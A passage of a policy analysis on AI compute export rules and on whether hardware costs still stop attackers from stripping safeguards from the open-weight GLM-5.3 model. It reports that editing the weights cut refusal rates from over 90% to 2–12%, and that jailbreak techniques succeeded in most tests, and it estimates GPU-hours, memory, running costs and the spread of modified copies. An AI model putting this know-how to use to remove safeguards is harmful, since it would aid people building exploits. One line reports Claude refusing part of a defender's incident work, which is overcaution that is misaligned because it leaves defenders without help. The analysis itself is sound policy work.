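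The rule may still lead to more identity checks on small customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. A data centre that has to produce these records may find it simplest to question every customer. But the questions concern ownership and nationality, so a European hobbyist or an American start-up that wanted to strip a model's safeguards could answer truthfully and continue.

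Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court could also conclude that BIS needs one.

### Objections to stricter checks

For cloud companies, the main objection is the cost of compliance. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (2024) warned technology companies of substantial new burdens from the 2024 proposal. Commerce had already said it believed many providers collect the required information, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought this might be "a pious hope". On the Remote Access Security Act, Crowell & Moring note that cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building their procedures on the understanding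 that renting out computing power is not an export.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objects to the proposal on privacy grounds. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without demanding documents from American ones too. Providers would also have to store foreign customers' card numbers, telephone numbers and internet addresses for long periods, which could conflict with European data protection law. CDT's most specific complaint is that the required reports on AI training would include some information that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

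The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* questions whether identity checks would find the right people. In cybersecurity, for example, the libertarian think tank doubts that regulators could separate dangerous work from routine work, and expects some companies to give up legitimate projects to avoid scrutiny. It would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger defences. But penalties and enforcement depend on finding the culprit, which is harder when providers keep no record of their customers.

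Cato's doubt about telling good work from bad also applies to fine-tuning, but the objections are weaker for some kinds of provider than for others. A rule covering all cloud customers would mean collecting data on millions of people to find a few, and server companies still wouldn't know what their customers were training. Far fewer hosted services offer the largest models, and they already have the account details and training data. Checks by these services would intrude less on privacy and reveal more, but they wouldn't affect someone who rents a single eight-GPU server for a day and runs their own software.

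## GLM-5.3 and the dispute over whether hardware still protects

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and the technology site Tom's Hardware disagreed about whether the cost of hardware still kept attackers from modifying GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had launched in August. A server that can hold a model with more than 700 billion parameters rents for roughly $500 to $1,000 a day.

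*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report for Anthropic dated 29 September, found that the model can build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. After Anthropic's researchers edited its weights, the model refused 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests on three tests, down from over 90 per cent, and its scores on science questions did not drop. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by Vonk (2026), who usually argues for running models at home.

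Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* accepts that people can strip the safeguards and calls the finding unsurprising. But it objects that modifying and running such a model takes so much computing power that the expense may be the biggest hurdle for attackers.

### Two models and one set of figures

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion, of which 18 billion are active, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* and News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). Some pages give 744 billion for the large model. According to SemiAnalysis, that number comes from the figure Z.ai gave for GLM-5, an earlier model with the same architecture, while 753 billion comes from counting the values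 stored in the model files.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 753 billion | 320 billion |
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 18 billion |
| Weights in BF16 | 1,506 GB | 640 GB |
| Weights in FP8 | 753 GB | 320 GB |
| Full-parameter training, at 16 bytes | 12,048 GB | 5,120 GB |

Tom's Hardware says GLM-5.3 needs 306 GB of memory in FP8. At one byte per parameter, that figure can only be for the smaller Flash model, whose 320 GB come to about 298 GB in binary gigabytes. The article's next figure, however, is for the large model. It says that generating 100 tokens per second requires 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is 100 times the 40 GB of active weights that GLM-5.3 reads for each token. The mistake understates the memory needed, so correcting it slightly strengthens the article's case. The eight H200s the article prices have 1,128 GB, enough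 for the full model in FP8.

Reports also differ on which model took the 2,200 GPU-hours. Tom's Hardware assigns them to Flash, while Vonk and *Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the Italian site TuttoTech, assign them to GLM-5.3. The refusal rates suggest it was GLM-5.3, the larger model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives about 3 and 2 per cent on two of the three tests, which leaves 12 per cent for the third. The average is just under 6 per cent, which matches the 6 per cent that Tom's Hardware reports for the full GLM-5.3 after the edit, compared with 14 per cent for Flash. The Italian article also links the 2,200 hours to the same range of 2 to 12 per cent.

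The matter is unsettled because Anthropic edited both Flash and GLM-5.3, and the total GPU-hours might cover both. If they cover only Flash, the same work on GLM-5.3, which has 2.2 times as many active parameters, might take 4,900 GPU-hours and cost $9,800.

The $1,200 figure comes from a footnote in which, as Vonk explains, Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 GPU-hours. Both of Anthropic's prices assume $2 per GPU-hour. At the $3.79 that Tom's Hardware quotes for an H200, the 600-hour job would cost $2,274 and the larger job $8,338. On a single eight-GPU node, the 600-hour job would take just over three days and the larger one eleven and a half.

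### Why an edit needs so little memory

Full-parameter training of GLM-5.3 would need 12 terabytes of memory, or eleven H200 nodes, mostly for gradients and optimizer states, which an edit doesn't use. An editing program also makes no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. It needs only enough memory for the model and the text being processed, which fits on one H200 node in FP8 or two in BF16.

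Editing saves much less memory when compared with adapter training. Snowflake needed only about 15 GB per GPU beyond the weights to train adapters for Llama 3.1 405B on short texts. Dividing GLM-5.3's FP8 weights evenly across eight H200s puts 94 GB on each and leaves 47 GB free, which suggests the same node could either edit the model or train adapters for it. At this size, the main advantage of editing is that it avoids the training software, which has to pass gradients through thousands of experts without running out of memory.

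Writing the edited values to disk takes even less hardware. Vonk counts 141 files of weights, which would average a little over 5 GB each in FP8, and a laptop can open a file of that size. The server is for running the model, first to work out what to change and then to check whether the change worked.

*Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3* reports that Anthropic used 2,200 GPU-hours for both the edit and its testing. Most of that time probably went to running the model while the team tried different versions and measured the results. An edit involves no training, and Snowflake needed only 192 GPU-hours to train adapters on 20 million tokens for a model with ten times as many active parameters. A less careful team could stop much sooner, but it would risk releasing a model with damage it hadn't noticed. The science scores offer some reassurance about such damage, but Perplexity's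 R1 1776 also looked undamaged until Microsoft tested it on mathematics in Chinese.

For some purposes, attackers may not need to modify GLM-5.3 at all. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, with the edited model at 100 per cent. Vonk reports that each technique was tried 50 times. The edited model complied every time, and the better of two techniques that leave the weights unchanged worked 46 times. The $4,400 edit gained only four more successes, but it lasts, while the other techniques have to work again on every request.

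### What it costs to run the result

Tom's Hardware calculates a running cost of $8,422 for 100 million tokens. Eight H200s at $3.79 each per hour cost $30.32 an hour, and at 100 tokens per second the work takes 278 hours, or eleven and a half days. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the server works on one text at a time.

A single user of GLM-5.3 sees about 100 tokens per second. Z.ai's model card uses 115, a measurement by Artificial Analysis, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists 90. The servers behind those figures handle many users at once. The DeepLearning.AI article says Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, so 100 million would cost $440, about a nineteenth of the Tom's Hardware figure. Z.ai might be selling below cost, and News Anyway reports that it had an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025. But a subsidy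 is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Most of the gap probably comes from batching, which means generating the next token for many texts in the same step. To produce a token, the GPUs must read the active weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. A server working on one text reads 40 GB of weights for a single token, while a server working on 64 can use each weight it reads for several texts. Batching helps less in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because different texts use different experts and the server has to read more of the model at each step.

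At worst, every step would read all 753 GB. Nvidia rates the H200's memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them could in theory complete about 50 such steps per second. If they completed 30 in practice, and each step added one token to each of 64 texts, they would generate 1,920 tokens per second. The calculations would require only about 5 per cent of the computing speed that Meta's H100s sustained in training.

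| Texts at once | Speed of each text | Total speed | Time for 100 million tokens | Cost at $30.32 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s | 11.6 days | $8,422 |
| 8 | 60 tokens/s | 480 tokens/s | 2.4 days | $1,755 |
| 64 | 30 tokens/s | 1,920 tokens/s | 14.5 hours | $439 |

The speeds in the lower two rows are assumptions chosen to fit the hardware, and a real server might be faster or slower. Long texts would slow it down. The model keeps a record, called the KV cache, of everything it has read and written so far. After the weights are loaded, 64 texts would have to share the remaining 375 GB, or less than 6 GB each. Tom's Hardware recommends setting aside about as much memory for this cache as for the weights. That may be sensible for long sessions, but the amount needed depends on how much text the server is handling and isn't a fixed proportion of the model's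 size.

Batching only helps someone who has many texts to process, such as a criminal writing thousands of fraudulent messages or someone making hundreds of attempts at the same exploit. In Anthropic's main exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and the attempts in such a test don't have to run one after another.

A single long session gains nothing from batching, but it also produces fewer than 100 million tokens. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash ran for eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and turned known flaws in the Chrome browser into a working exploit. Renting eight H200s for that long would cost $243, but Flash needs only four, which would cost $121. In another test, the full GLM-5.3 ran for a day and found previously unknown flaws in a browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The same work would cost $728 on the eight-GPU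 server, if the model runs there about as fast as it did for Anthropic.

At Z.ai's prices, the session with Flash cost $20.40. Tom's Hardware estimates that this would buy 100 to 300 million tokens, depending on the mix of input and output. But a model generating 100 tokens per second produces fewer than 3 million in eight hours. Unless many copies were running in parallel, nearly all the other tokens must have been input. Input adds up because an agent typically resends its growing history to the model at every step. A server processes input in large blocks, far faster than it generates output, and can keep the repeated parts in memory. Pricing 100 million tokens as if the model generated them all therefore greatly overstates the cost of a session like this.

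So the running cost is a few hundred dollars for one attempt, or for 100 million tokens on a busy server. That is still a lot of money for a teenager, and the user also has to rent the machine and get the software working. Someone whose home computer has enough host memory can avoid the rental, but the model will run much more slowly.

Skill may be a greater limit than money. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported one researcher's view that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted, and that many AI-written exploits found in real attacks weren't very good. Those remarks concerned GLM-5.2, which is much weaker at this work than GLM-5.3. Anthropic's sessions suggest that an attacker now needs less time, but the 20 minutes of attention came from professional researchers who knew what to ask for.

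### Anthropic's interest and the case for defenders

Anthropic profits from the view that powerful models are safer on a company's own servers. It keeps its weights private, GLM-5.3 competes with it at a low price, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing. Anthropic's post ends by asking governments to test the successors of GLM-5.3, and Vonk similarly thinks the concern behind this request can be both sincere and convenient.

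The main claims have some independent support. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. In its earlier assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists hostile prompts. But the figures for GPU-hours and for refusal rates after the edit are Anthropic's own.

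CAISI was less alarmed about how close the model had come to its American rivals, placing GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. Vonk reports that on ExploitGym, one of CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 per cent and the best US model 44.4 per cent. The gap appears much smaller in Anthropic's own comparison, where GLM-5.3 had 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to approved users. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the similar results are consistent with a lag of about four months.

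Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. However, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested their safety with selected security partners. The delay gave those partners a head start, but testing before release cannot stop people from editing the weights afterwards.

Z.ai responded to Anthropic that defenders use its models too. Within hours of the post, Li Zixuan, Z.ai's head of global operations, claimed that GLM-5.3 had already helped protect 389 open-source projects and found 4,249 vulnerabilities. At the model's launch, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported the company's claim of more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. These are Z.ai's own counts, and both companies stand to gain from their claims.

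A case from July is more persuasive because a third party needed help. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the intrusion after Claude refused part of the work, according to *Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3*. Defenders obstructed by a model's safeguards have a good reason to want one that refuses less. Tom's Hardware maintains that people make most modified models for simulated attacks, in which a company tests its own security.

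Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities benefit defenders. Approved users of Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The disagreement is over who should have access. Anthropic would vet users, which leaves out defenders it doesn't know or chooses not to serve. Meta and Nvidia argue for open models, saying that wider access speeds up innovation. High running costs don't favour defenders either, because a volunteer maintaining a small open-source project may find it harder to pay $728 for a day's search than a criminal who expects to profit.

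### One copy for everyone

The strongest reply to the hardware argument is that one capable person can modify the model and publish the result for everyone else to download. This had already happened by the time Anthropic published its warning. According to Kumari, several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

Tom's Hardware mentions that modified models are common on Hugging Face, but still includes the cost of modification in the attacker's expenses. Anyone who downloads a working copy avoids that cost, whether the original modification took 600 GPU-hours or 4,900. They pay only to run the model, which takes one server and no knowledge of how to change weights.

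Volunteers reduce the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 by compressing it. A copy of Z.ai's model card from early September lists 37 quantized versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones. In a typical 4-bit format, the model would take about 420 GB, which fits on one node of older H100s with more than 200 GB to spare. Anyone can compress a modified copy in the same way, though rounding the weights again may undo part of the modification.

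Someone could also run a modified model and sell access to it, so customers would need no hardware of their own. Criminals already buy malicious chatbots from one another, according to Axios, and a threat analyst at the security company Halcyon pointed out that GLM-5.2 lets them build their own. A seller with many customers can batch their requests, so the cost would be nearer to $4 per million tokens than to the $84 implied by the Tom's Hardware calculation. Finding and shutting down such a service would be easier than removing a file that thousands of people have saved.

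Someone who downloads a published copy can't tell from the file whether its editor tested it much. Some copies may still refuse many requests, and others may have lost abilities along with the refusals. Checking for these problems requires running the full model on a wide range of questions, which Nous found could occupy a whole node for days with its largest model. Most users will presumably rely on other users' opinions instead. A library can also delete a copy, but people who have already downloaded it will still have it.

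### Whether size makes modified copies rarer

If hardware still protected the largest models, people should modify them less often than small ones, later, or with worse results. Totals such as the 8,000 from CBS News can't show this because they don't separate models by size. Even a count by size could mislead, because developers release many more small models than large ones and hobbyists have more use for small ones. A fair comparison would measure the share of models in each size class that had a working modified copy a month after release.

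GLM-5.3's own page covers one large model, but it doesn't sort the three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones by purpose, so the counts don't show how many have weakened safeguards. They do suggest that far more people were compressing the model than training it further. The difficulty of training a model this large could explain the gap, but compressed copies are also more useful to most people.

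Individual cases don't show a long delay between a model's release and its modification. Nous had its own version of Llama 3.1 405B within weeks, Perplexity took about a month to modify DeepSeek-R1, and modified copies of GLM-5.3 took days. But people wrote about these cases because someone succeeded. A large model that nobody bothered to modify, or that people tried and failed to modify, would attract much less attention.

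In Anthropic's tests, the full GLM-5.3 refused 6 per cent of harmful requests after the edit, while Flash, which has less than half as many parameters, refused 14 per cent. One pair of models from one developer can't establish a trend, and a team with Anthropic's resources may get better results on a large model than a volunteer would. Still, the comparison is some evidence that extra parameters don't make refusals harder to remove once the hardware is available.

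Even if few people modify large models, that might not offer much protection. If 1,000 people modify a small model and only two modify a large one, the modified large model is just as available to anyone who can run it, provided one of the two versions is good. The number of versions matters mainly because more attempts make a good one more likely and several versions are harder to remove than one.

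The models that need the most hardware are not necessarily the most dangerous. *GLM-5.3* reports that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvement came from later training. In Z.ai's own measurements, its score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, while the memory needed to run or modify it stayed the same. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3, and scored 32.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British AI safety institutes tested K3 in July, it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the test's 41 tasks.
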